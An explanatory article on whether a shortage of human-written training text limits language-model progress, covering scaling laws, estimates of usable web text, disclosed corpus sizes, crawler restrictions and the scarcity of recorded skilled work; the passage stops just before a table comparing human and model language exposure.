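# Whether a shortage of training data limits AI progress, and how far post-training can sustain it

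## How language models use data, and what a shortage of it means

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and developers have made them more capable in large part by training bigger networks on more of it. The usable stock of that text is finite. Researchers disagree about whether this will slow AI progress and how far other kinds of training, which need less human writing, can take over.

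Models process text in units called tokens, each about 0.8 of an English word, so a trillion tokens is roughly 800 billion words. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values in the network that training adjusts. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Pretraining takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so doubling either the parameters or the tokens doubles the compute.

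### The stages of training

Developers rarely publish the data behind their models. Two recent exceptions cover the whole training sequence. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, and *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The network starts with no knowledge of language. It assigns a probability to every possible next token in a passage, and a training algorithm adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Repeated over trillions of tokens, this gives the model most of its knowledge and its general command of language. The Olmo 3 models trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from web crawls, plus a large collection of academic PDFs. The largest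 K2-Horizon model, with 375 billion parameters, trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and text in many languages. Pretraining no longer uses only human-written text. About 10 trillion of the tokens that the K2 Team prepared for pretraining were synthetic, meaning that a model had written or rewritten them.

Midtraining continues next-token prediction on a smaller and more selective mixture of data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually with more code, mathematics and instructions in the mix and a data volume between the two. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens of mathematics, code, questions with answers, and worked reasoning, followed by another 50 or 100 billion tokens rich in long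 documents so that the model could handle long inputs. The K2 Team used 1.9 trillion tokens in the equivalent stages and included records of models carrying out tasks with software tools.

Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates examples of the behaviour its developers want, such as a request with a good reply or a problem with a full solution. Developers used to have few of these examples, but the K2 Team used 330 billion tokens of them for its largest model, which is still only about 2 percent of the amount used in pretraining. Some developers, including Ettinger and colleagues, add a round of preference tuning, which uses pairs of answers, one better than the other.

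Reinforcement learning instead needs a set of tasks, each with some way to judge the result. The model attempts the tasks and learns from the text it writes in doing so. The K2 Team had copies of its model work in sandboxes, use search engines and interact with simulated users. A program called a verifier scored each outcome, and training made the successful behaviour more likely. A developer can therefore have plenty of text but run short of good tasks and reliable graders. The order of these steps varies. Olmo 3 was trained on examples first and with reinforcement learning last, whereas the K2 Team finished its flagship model with a round of examples to fix weaknesses that remained after reinforcement learning.

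A trained model can also give better answers by using more computing when it responds. Olmo 3 Think writes out a long chain of intermediate reasoning before it answers, while Olmo 3 Instruct replies directly, which is faster and uses less computing. This reasoning consumes no training data, but a model first has to learn to do it, and both teams trained their models on reasoning examples for that purpose.

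The training stages differ more clearly in method than in data. According to the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Zyphra, every phase of pretraining and midtraining included long written-out reasoning, which developers once kept for fine-tuning. It made up most of the midtraining mixture. Developers therefore increasingly seek the same skilled material for the earlier stages as for post-training.

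### The scaling law of 2022

How much does more text help? Most discussion of data limits starts from a formula that researchers at DeepMind published in 2022. At the time, developers were following earlier advice to put extra compute mainly into bigger models: for ten times the compute, 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and saw 300 billion tokens. To check the advice, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each, and fitted a curve to the results:

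L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. E is the error that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the error added by the model's limited size, and the third is the error added by limited data. These two terms shrink slowly as N and D grow, respectively.

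Since compute is about 6 × N × D, a developer with a fixed budget has to trade parameters (N) against tokens (D). Minimising L under that constraint gives a best model size that grows as compute to the power b/(a+b), and a best amount of data that grows as compute to the power a/(a+b). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that because a and b are nearly equal, both powers are close to one half, and the ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with the budget. A hundred times the compute calls for about ten times the parameters and ten times the text.

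The ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues project that a model with 67 billion parameters should be trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, one with a trillion parameters on 21.2 trillion, and one with ten trillion on 216.2 trillion. They tested the idea on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which was four times larger and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0 percent for Gopher. After this, developers had to plan for text as well as chips.

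### What frozen data costs a growing model

The formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of running out of data. A model with 750 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens fits the 20-to-1 rule. With the published constants, its data term is about 0.084 and its size term about 0.037. Suppose the model then grows twentyfold, to 15 trillion parameters.

| | Size term | Data term | Loss |
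|---|---|---|---|
| 750 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 0.037 | 0.084 | 1.811 |
| 15 trillion parameters, 300 trillion tokens | 0.013 | 0.036 | 1.740 |
| 15 trillion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 0.013 | 0.084 | 1.787 |

Loss falls by about 0.072 if the text grows along with the model, but by only 0.024, a third as much, if the corpus stays at 15 trillion tokens. With the corpus fixed at that size, loss cannot drop below 1.774, the sum of E and the fixed data term, however large the model becomes. These small differences matter, since the same constants put Gopher and Chinchilla only about 0.057 apart, and Chinchilla was clearly a worthwhile improvement.

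The example illustrates the problem but doesn't reliably measure its size. One reason is that the published constants are faulty. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a figure and refitted the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They found that the DeepMind team's fitting procedure had stopped too early and that the published constants were rounded too coarsely. Those constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts the ratio of about 20 that the DeepMind team had found by two other methods and used for Chinchilla. The new fit, with E = 1.8172, B = 2085.43 and a data exponent of 0.3658, is consistent with the lower ratio. It also makes data matter less at this scale. The data term becomes about 0.032 at 15 trillion tokens and 0.011 at 300 trillion, so freezing the corpus removes about half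 of the gain instead of two thirds. Both versions of the calculation extrapolate far beyond the evidence, since no model used in the fit was trained on more than 500 billion tokens.

A second weakness has the opposite effect. The formula adds the two penalties together, so it implies that a shortage of text raises the loss of small and large models by the same amount. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* by training models of five sizes on four fixed amounts of text, with as many passes over the text as gave the best result. The gap in loss between a smaller corpus and the largest one was wider for larger models. This makes sense because a large model can use text that a small one lacks the capacity to absorb. If the pattern holds at full scale, a frozen supply of data would hurt the largest models more than the worked example suggests.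 But the experiments used at most 1.4 billion parameters and 400 million tokens, which is too small a scale to support a forecast for frontier models.

The 2022 law is a historical starting point. It assumes every token is new and doesn't cover repeated text or anything after pretraining.

### Overtraining

Few developers now keep to 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. A company that serves a model to millions of people also pays for every answer, and answers cost more when the model has more parameters. The company can therefore save money overall by training a smaller model on far more text than the ratio advises, a practice known as overtraining. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) cites the cost of running models as the reason scaling research now has to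 consider ratios far above 20.

The compute used to train Chinchilla could instead train a model a tenth of the size, with 7 billion parameters, on ten times the text, 14 trillion tokens. By the formula, the smaller model's loss would be 0.02 to 0.06 higher, depending on whose constants one uses, but it would cost roughly a tenth as much to run. Many developers would accept that trade, and they would then need ten times as much text for the same training compute.

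Current small models go much further. The 3.7-billion-parameter model in *K2-Horizon* trained on about 22 trillion tokens, or about 5,900 per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would have trained on only 74 billion, and 22 trillion would have been enough for a model with 1.1 trillion parameters. Overtraining therefore uses up a given corpus with a fraction of the compute that training at 20 to 1 would take. A developer who runs short of text can still go back to larger models and lower ratios and accept higher running costs.

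### Quantity, quality and coverage

So far "data" has meant a number of tokens, and the formula includes nothing else about them. But a developer with trillions of tokens may still lack the ones it needs. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* in September 2026. The paper separates three kinds of shortage, a distinction it credits to Herbie Bradley.

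A shortage of quantity means that the developer has too little of a kind of data it already holds, such as text like Wikipedia. A shortage of quality means that the data show a skill, but at too low a level. For example, a corpus may be full of school mathematics but contain few step-by-step expert solutions to hard problems. A shortage of coverage means that the data leave something out altogether. Forethought's example is a financial model in Excel. A corpus may hold many finished spreadsheets but no record of how an analyst builds one.

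The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More web pages help with quantity. Developers can raise average quality without new text by filtering out the worst of it, but filtering can't supply a skill that the corpus lacks. For that, someone has to record people at work or build tasks in which a model can practise. The measurements also differ. Loss is an average over text that resembles the corpus, so it can keep falling while a model remains useless at work that people rarely write down.

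Forethought judges that limits on the quantity and quality of data already somewhat reduce the gains from larger pretraining runs. It also judges that coverage, meaning whether the data includes examples of the skills a model needs, may become the obstacle to automating AI research, because code is abundant but little data demonstrates good research judgement. Forethought makes the claim about pretraining in passing and gives no measurement. The claim about research depends on how widely the skills that models gain from reinforcement learning carry over to other tasks.

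Some researchers think the stock of human text is running out, and that pretraining, the stage that later training builds on, will yield less and less once it does. Others think there are enough tokens but too few varied and skilled examples, which developers must collect or create for each field. Still others expect reinforcement learning, synthetic data and better use of models' existing abilities to sustain progress even if the supply of human text stops growing.

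## The view that human text is running out

Developers have more than doubled the size of their largest training sets each year, while people add to the web only slowly. If both trends continue, a single training run will eventually use all the public text worth using. The best-known estimate of when that will happen comes from six researchers at Epoch AI. In *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), they estimated how much public text exists and how fast developers would use it, and they rebuilt both estimates in 2024. A summary of the new version, published under the same title (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), gives a median of 2028 for the year in which models use up the public text, with an 80 percent interval of 2026 to 2032.

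The six researchers expect synthetic data, other media and more efficient learning to make up for the missing text, so they don't predict that progress will stop then. Pessimists accept their calculations but doubt that these remedies will work.

### How much usable text exists

Nobody has a complete list of web pages, so the Epoch AI team used Google's index as a stand-in. They searched Google for 100 words whose frequency in ordinary web text they knew and noted how many results it reported for each. If a word appears on one page in a thousand, for example, and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index holds about 250 billion pages. The estimates from the 100 words varied widely, with a median of 250 billion pages and a 95 percent interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

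The average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, judging by Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. A token takes up about four bytes. So the indexed web contains roughly

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The published median is somewhat higher, at 510 trillion tokens, probably because the team drew each input from a range and the ranges are lopsided. The 95 percent interval runs from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion, and most of that spread comes from the page count. As a check, the team estimated how much text internet users upload each year and added up the yearly totals. That gave 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web, including the parts search engines can't reach, which serves as an upper bound.

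Much of this text is useless for training. Villalobos and colleagues reviewed other researchers' experiments with filtering web crawls, one of which got its best results after discarding about 90 percent of the original text. They concluded that developers can use between 10 and 40 percent of web text, after removing duplicates, without much loss of performance. A model can also train on the same text several times, with diminishing returns, and they treated this as multiplying the stock by up to five.

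Mid-range values for both adjustments reproduce the published result. A fifth of 510 trillion is about 100 trillion distinct tokens, and tripling that to account for repetition gives about 300 trillion. The 90 percent interval for this effective stock is 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Only about a third of the stock is distinct text, which matters when comparing it with the size of a real corpus.

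### When training sets would catch up

For the demand side, the team fitted a trend to about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024. Training sets grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, and the largest in 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens. To reach 300 trillion they have to grow thirtyfold:

10 trillion × 2.4^t = 300 trillion, so t = ln 30 / ln 2.4 ≈ 3.9 years

The calculation therefore gives 2028. The table repeats it with the ends of the published ranges, to show where most of the interval comes from. Each entry is the number of years after 2024 at which the lines cross.

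| Effective stock | Growth of 1.9 times a year | Growth of 2.4 times a year | Growth of 3.0 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | 3.7 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 300 trillion tokens | 5.5 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 trillion tokens | 7.4 | 5.3 | 4.2 |

The full forecast averages this trend with a second projection, based on the compute developers will be able to afford and the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The two agree until about 2030, after which the compute-based projection flattens because chips, electricity and money are also limited. Training a model on the whole stock in 2028 would take about 5 × 10^28 operations.

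The argument's main strength is that it depends little on the size of the web. If training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, doubling the stock of text delays the date they reach its size by less than ten months, and a tenfold error in the stock shifts that date by only 2.6 years. The team estimates that the stock itself grows by at most 10 percent a year, which is too slow to matter. The argument is much more sensitive to the growth rate of training sets.

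Overtraining uses up the stock of text sooner. At a fixed compute budget, a developer who raises the ratio of tokens to parameters fivefold needs √5, or about 2.2, times as much text. That is roughly one year's growth, so the stock runs out in 2027. Overtraining by a factor of 100 takes ten times the text and moves the date to 2025. Villalobos and colleagues built a simple model of revenues and costs in which even this much overtraining could be the most profitable choice, depending on how demand responds to price and quality. But the largest models tend to be less overtrained, because overtraining them costs the most. Meta overtrained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 nearly a hundredfold, but the 70-billion-parameter version only about tenfold.

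The team has already moved the date once, which is a reason to distrust it. In 2022 they estimated the supply of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens, roughly half from the web and half from books, papers and other curated sources, and expected it to run out by 2024. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. The finding that models can be trained on the same text more than once raised it by another factor of two to five.

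But both corrections changed what counts as usable text without finding any new text, and there is a limit to how often such changes can happen. If every page in Google's index were worth training on, the stock would grow fivefold, which would delay the shortage by less than two years.

Progress wouldn't end on the crossing date either. A developer could keep enlarging the model while the text stays the same, as in the worked example of the frozen corpus. The Epoch AI team calculates that this could yield as much progress as another hundredfold increase in compute would with unlimited text, but would require a hundred to a thousand times more compute. They expect progress to continue for three to six more years, slowing until it plateaus.

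### Private text, images and video

The forecast counts only public text. Other stocks of data are huge, as critics most often point out, but a growing training set would quickly use them up too.

The Epoch AI team estimated the amount of private text on all closed platforms from its estimates for Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and Reddit, scaling each up by the site's share of web traffic. The results ranged from 140 trillion to 3,000 trillion tokens, with a typical value of 760 trillion. The team put instant messages at more than 1,000 trillion tokens. The true figure for messages is probably about 50% higher, because the paper converts an average message of 5.66 words into 4.5 tokens, when at 0.8 words per token it should be about 7. The team estimated that using all this private text would delay the shortage by about a year and a half.

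They also doubted that anyone could use this text. Training on private messages would violate their writers' privacy and invite lawsuits. Competing companies hold the text, so no single developer could collect it all. Social media posts are probably worse training material than web pages.

For images, the estimate is 300 trillion tokens. People take a trillion or more photographs a year, and the team counts ten years' worth, at about 30 text tokens per photograph. For video, the published estimate is 1,350 trillion. It starts from the 500 hours of video uploaded to YouTube every minute and assumes that YouTube holds 7 percent of the world's stock. With the paper's stated value of 30 tokens per second of video, the same calculation gives about 4,000 trillion. This threefold difference equals only about 15 months of growth.

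A better objection is that video, unlike text, is easy to produce. The team calculates that the camera sensors made in 2020 alone could record, in one year, a thousand times as much video as is now on the web, so a shortage of footage is unlikely. It is much less clear whether more footage would make a model better at reasoning or writing. Experiments have shown that text and other media can reinforce each other in training, but the team knew of no reliable measure of how much text a given amount of video can replace.

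Developers could also pay people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars, so hiring writers is a poor way to enlarge a general corpus, though it could plausibly supply special kinds of text.

### What developers have disclosed

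Two years of new models now make it possible to test the forecast. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, often publish their token counts. In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15.6 trillion tokens and Alibaba increased its training data from 7 to 18 trillion tokens with Qwen2.5, according to the model descriptions in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026). Two other Chinese developers have since used much more. *GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, reports 28.5 trillion tokens, including midtraining. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 32 trillion for its smaller model and 33 trillion for its larger one.

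Many recent models use far less. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) reports 19.7 trillion tokens, *Motif 3* (2026) 12.5 trillion and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) 8.2 trillion. Hugging Face's 2025 model SmolLM3 used 11.2 trillion across pretraining and midtraining, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026).

If training sets had grown 2.4 times a year from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, they would have reached about 58 trillion by 2026. DeepSeek-V4 used 33 trillion, little more than half of that. This was roughly double the number used for Llama 3 two years earlier, which implies annual growth of about 1.45 times. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but at that rate training sets would not reach 300 trillion tokens until around 2032, compared with about the end of 2028 if the old growth rate returned. Both dates are within the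 published interval.

The published counts also exaggerate how much human text developers have used, for two reasons:

- Some of the tokens are synthetic, as in the K2-Horizon corpus. The developers of Solar Open generated 4.5 trillion tokens with other models.
- Some are repeats. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists the size of each source, how many times the model went through it, and the "effective" total that results. A bare statement that a model trained on so many trillion tokens may include such repeats.

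Counts from different developers aren't fully comparable either, because each may split text into tokens differently. Motif 3's 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers its developers compared. Adding the corpora together also wouldn't show how much of the web developers have covered, because different developers can train on the same text. About 70 percent of the Motif 3 corpus, for example, comes from collections that the chip company Nvidia has released to the public.

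DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are about a third of the roughly 100 trillion distinct, usable tokens in the Epoch AI estimate. If only 10 percent of web text is usable, the low end of Epoch's range, the supply is 51 trillion and DeepSeek used nearly two thirds of it. So the open developers probably haven't run out of text, but they aren't far from having to rely heavily on repetition.

With more compute, developers would quickly reach the limit of the available text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token, so its pretraining took about 10^25 operations. At that budget, the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, which comes from models that use all their parameters for every token, gives under 6 trillion tokens. A developer with a hundred times the compute who kept DeepSeek's proportions would need ten times the text, or 330 trillion tokens,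 which is slightly more than the whole effective stock.

Training sets may have grown more slowly than expected because good text is already getting scarce. GLM-5's developers describe a classifier that picks out useful knowledge from web pages of middling to low quality, and they got 28 percent more distinct code tokens by collecting newer copies of code repositories and more web pages that contain code. DeepSeek's engineers removed machine-generated and templated pages from their web data. But any developer who wants a better model would do these things, even if text were plentiful. Developers may instead have found better uses for their money than a larger corpus. The token counts can't show which explanation is right.

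The laboratories with the most compute should meet a shortage first, and they disclose the least. Villalobos and colleagues had to leave GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra out of their data because OpenAI and Google hadn't published the sizes of the training sets. They inferred about 13 trillion tokens for each model from estimates of training compute, assuming 20 tokens per parameter. If either company had used five times as many tokens per parameter, the same calculation would give 29 trillion.

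### "Peak data"

The closed laboratories have supplied some well-known statements instead of numbers. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, spoke at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024. He called data "the fossil fuel of AI" and said "we've hit peak data and there'll be no more" (transcript in CEOInterviews, *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*). He argued that compute keeps growing through better hardware, better algorithms and larger clusters, but data can't grow because there is only one internet. He concluded that pretraining in its present form would end, though he thought existing data could still take AI further (Low, 2024).

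Sutskever's argument is the same as Epoch AI's, but he gave no figures for how much text exists or how much OpenAI had used. His comparison with oil is also imperfect because data files, unlike oil, can be copied, as The Decoder points out. It suggests that models instead run out of knowledge they can still extract from the files.

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, went further in an interview streamed in January 2025, claiming that AI training had exhausted the sum of human knowledge (Fortune, 2025). He said this happened in 2024 and that developers had run out of "the entire internet, all books ever written, and all interesting videos" (Nairametrics, 2025). Neither report includes figures to support this. The claim is hard to believe if taken literally, because the corpora of 15 to 18 trillion tokens that Meta and Alibaba used in 2024 amount to 3 or 4 percent of the text on the indexed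 web, and to less than a fifth of the part that is probably usable.

Sutskever and Musk had presumably seen the training data of a closed laboratory, so their statements deserve some weight. They may have meant that the best text had already been used and the rest was hardly worth adding. But DeepSeek trained on about twice as many tokens in 2026 as Meta had in 2024, so the size of training sets, at least, had not peaked when Sutskever spoke.

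### Limits on access

Epoch AI's estimate covers text that exists, but developers may not be able to collect all of it. Website owners have begun to restrict their access. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited 14,000 web domains that had supplied text to three public training corpora. It used archived copies from January 2016 to April 2024 to track each site's terms of service and its robots.txt, a file that lists which automated visitors, or crawlers, may read which pages.

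Restrictions rose steeply after the summer of 2023, when OpenAI and Google introduced crawlers that site owners could block by name. In mid-2023, about 1 percent of the tokens in the three corpora came from sites that completely barred at least one major AI developer or web archive. By April 2024 the share had risen to 5 to 7 percent. Among the largest sources, the share rose from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent within a year, and among news sites from 3 to nearly 45 percent. Sites' terms of service restricted the use of 45 to 55 percent of all tokens.

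These numbers hardly change the forecast. At a growth rate of 2.4 times a year, losing 7 percent of the stock brings the crossing date forward by one month, losing a third by less than six months, and losing 55 percent by eleven months.

Developers can still get some of the restricted text. No law requires crawlers to obey robots.txt, and most crawlers ignore terms of service, although Longpre and colleagues note that the terms may give owners some basis for legal action. Owners can also sell access to a developer whose crawler they block. And blocking doesn't remove copies that already exist. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined CommonPool, a collection of images and captions drawn from Common Crawl. Common Crawl's crawler obeys robots.txt, yet 353,000 robots.txt files from the sites in CommonPool now contain rules for that crawler. The study suggests that owners added these rules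 after Common Crawl had copied their pages.

The restrictions reduce the variety of the text more than its amount. News sites, forums and social media account for most of them, so a developer who respects robots.txt will collect relatively more from shops and company websites. Recent text is affected most, because older crawls still contain the same sites up to the day their owners blocked them. The restrictions also vary by developer. Among the largest sources in one corpus, sites with 25.9 percent of the tokens barred OpenAI's crawlers, compared with 4.1 percent for Meta's.

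Language also limits the supply of text. English accounts for about 45 percent of the pages in Common Crawl, and all other languages, including Chinese, share the rest. One estimate that Epoch AI cites puts English at 20 percent of web content, which would mean that Google and Common Crawl miss much of what people write in other languages. Correcting for this would multiply the stock by at most 2.25, equivalent to about eleven months of growth.

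Developers can build a large corpus despite a shortage of text in one language, because a model can learn from several languages at once. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu each assembled more text than Meta had in 2024. But the shortage still limits how well a model can learn that language and the knowledge people record in it. The developers of Solar Open, who wanted a model strong in Korean, describe the scarcity of good Korean text as a fundamental challenge. They responded with synthetic data, which made up as much as 64 percent of the mixture in the later phases of pretraining.

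## The view that the shortage is of varied and skilled examples

A corpus of 33 trillion tokens can contain almost nothing about how to do a particular job. Some researchers therefore think developers are short of good examples rather than of text. In their view, models do well at tasks for which the training data contains many skilled examples, and badly at other tasks. If they are right, more web pages of the usual kind would add little, and AI would move into new kinds of work only as fast as people record that work.

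### Finished work and the steps behind it

Suppose, as in Forethought's example, that a developer wants a model to build spreadsheets that estimate what a company is worth. A finished spreadsheet contains the formulas, the assumptions and the final estimate. Unlike the spreadsheet, a recording of the analyst's screen would show where she found the sales figures, which growth rates she tried first, and how she noticed that two totals disagreed and traced the error to one cell.

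A model needs to see the steps behind finished work because it has to choose each step itself and notice and repair its own mistakes. Finished files contain correct results but few examples of someone recovering from an error. People also have little reason to publish the steps. Clients want the result, so analysts delete their failed attempts or leave them on a company computer.

Recording people at work could fill the gap, but slowly. Forethought describes, and then rejects, a pessimistic version of this argument, in which today's methods would need millions of recordings of every job and collecting them would take years or decades. A thousand analysts who each recorded one complete spreadsheet per working day would take about four years to produce a million recordings. Developers have started to buy such material, and OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial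 models as training demonstrations.

### Why abilities are uneven

Leandro von Werra, a machine-learning researcher, uses this idea to explain why AI is good at some tasks and poor at others. In *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, he points out that early language models were already good at things the internet is full of, such as recipes, gift ideas and advertisements, but bad at programming and mathematics, for which the raw web text of the time had few good examples. Models improved at both once developers collected the right data.

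Programming is the main kind of work whose process is recorded on the web. Programmers store their work on sites such as GitHub, which keep every saved version along with the discussion of each change. Von Werra counts 28 million public repositories, more than a billion saved changes, and 500 million accepted proposals for changes each year. This is like having the analyst's screen recording as well as her spreadsheet. For mathematics, developers searched the web for university exercises and similar sources and added synthetic problems. The team that built Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math accumulated up to a trillion tokens.

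Programming and mathematics have another advantage besides plentiful data. A computer can run a program or check a proof, so a model can practise without a human teacher. Von Werra argues that rich data, not the structure of the problems, explains the progress in programming. But since the two fields have both advantages, their progress can't show which mattered more.

Von Werra's better evidence comes from distillation, in which one model learns from text that another wrote. DeepSeek used a complicated reinforcement learning process to teach its R1 model to reason at length. Much smaller models then learned the same behaviour through ordinary fine-tuning alone, using R1's written solutions. Von Werra concludes that models learn whatever good data demonstrates: "If we had superhuman data, we would train superhuman models by now." However, R1 acquired its skill through practice, so some of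 the examples a developer needs can come from a model instead of a person.

A year after announcing "peak data", Ilya Sutskever put more of the blame on how models learn. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career. Sutskever said that models resemble the first student because developers train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more. He suspects that developers also choose reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the tests they want models to do well on, which would explain why high test scores haven't brought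 equally large economic effects.

Evolution might explain some of the human advantage. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but only because human vision is already excellent. Sutskever accepts this explanation for sight and movement but doubts that it works for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He infers that people have a better way of learning, and thinks machines could have one too. Von Werra's argument implies that developers should collect data for each field in turn. If Sutskever is right, a better learning method would make much of that work unnecessary.

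### How accuracy depends on frequency

If the argument about examples is right, models should be more accurate about things that appear more often in their training data. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, tested this with trivia questions. They counted a training document as relevant if it mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where the poet was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25 percent of questions correctly when about ten documents were relevant, and more than 55 percent when about 10,000 were. So each tenfold increase in relevant documents added roughly ten percentage points. At that rate, doubling a corpus without changing its mixture would add about three points.

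A correlation like this could arise because rare questions are harder. To test this, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that originally had many relevant documents, which suggests that the documents caused the difference. They also compared five text corpora from different teams and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between corpora in the number of relevant documents per question. Another general web crawl would therefore mostly repeat the coverage of the last one.

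Image models follow a similar pattern. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as kinds of animal or activity, appeared in five training collections. They then tested 34 models on those concepts, 10 that match pictures with text and 24 that generate pictures. Performance rose by a steady amount with each tenfold increase in a concept's frequency. The pattern held when the team removed the 50 million images most similar to the test pictures from a collection of 200 million, so near-copies in the training data don't fully explain it.

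A newer test covers current language models and adds the effect of size. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics, from broad fields with millions of publications to subjects with fewer than 50. Software checked the title, authors and other details of each reference and gave it a score from 0 to 1. Across 16 of the models, the average score roughly followed

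quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

Here P is the number of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic, which stands in for its frequency in the training data, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The other symbols are fitted constants. Size and frequency together explained 60 percent of the variation in scores.

On the steep part of the curve, ten times as many publications raised the score by about 0.08, whereas ten times as many parameters raised it by about 0.22 in Meta's Llama family. By that rough comparison, a tenfold larger model makes up for having about 600 times fewer publications on a topic. This counts against the strict form of the argument, because a developer with a fixed corpus can still improve a model's knowledge of rare subjects by making the model larger, although the larger model can only recall what someone wrote down.

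In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious difficulty. They used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to test separately whether a model had stored each fact and whether it could retrieve it. For storage, they gave the model the passage leading up to a fact and had it supply the missing name or date. For retrieval, they asked four differently worded questions, two of them in the reverse direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without written-out reasoning they failed to retrieve 25 to 33 percent. Rare facts were only a few percentage points less likely to be stored than popular ones, but the gap in retrieval often exceeded 25 points. Across the models, reasoning before answering recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that they had stored but could not retrieve directly.

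Many of the errors that Kandpal and colleagues attributed to missing knowledge may therefore be failures to retrieve knowledge that today's models already have, and post-training could reduce them without any new text. The result applies to facts in Wikipedia, though, which developers are likely to include in any corpus. It doesn't extend to the analyst's spreadsheet, because a model can't retrieve steps that nobody recorded.

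General patterns also depend less on frequency than particular facts do. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) reports that language models do much worse on rare words than on common ones, but suggests that their syntactic ability comes from sources other than word frequency. For example, a model that splits "cats" into "cat" and "-s" can detect that a verb doesn't agree with the noun even if the noun was rare in its training data.

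### Words heard and tokens read

Gaps in coverage would matter less if models could learn from fewer examples. A trainee analyst can watch a colleague build a few spreadsheets and then try to build one. If a model could do the same, a developer would need a handful of recordings instead of a million.

Researchers often measure the difference by comparing how much language people and models take in. Children hear fewer than 100 million words by age 13, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which reports on a competition to train models on amounts of text closer to what a child hears. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) puts the figure at about 350 million words for a college-age person. Among older models, GPT-2 was trained on about 8 billion tokens, according to *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human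 Linguistic Cognition* (2025), and *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives 300 billion for Pythia, a family of research models. The table converts tokens at 0.8 words each and adds the larger DeepSeek-V4 model.

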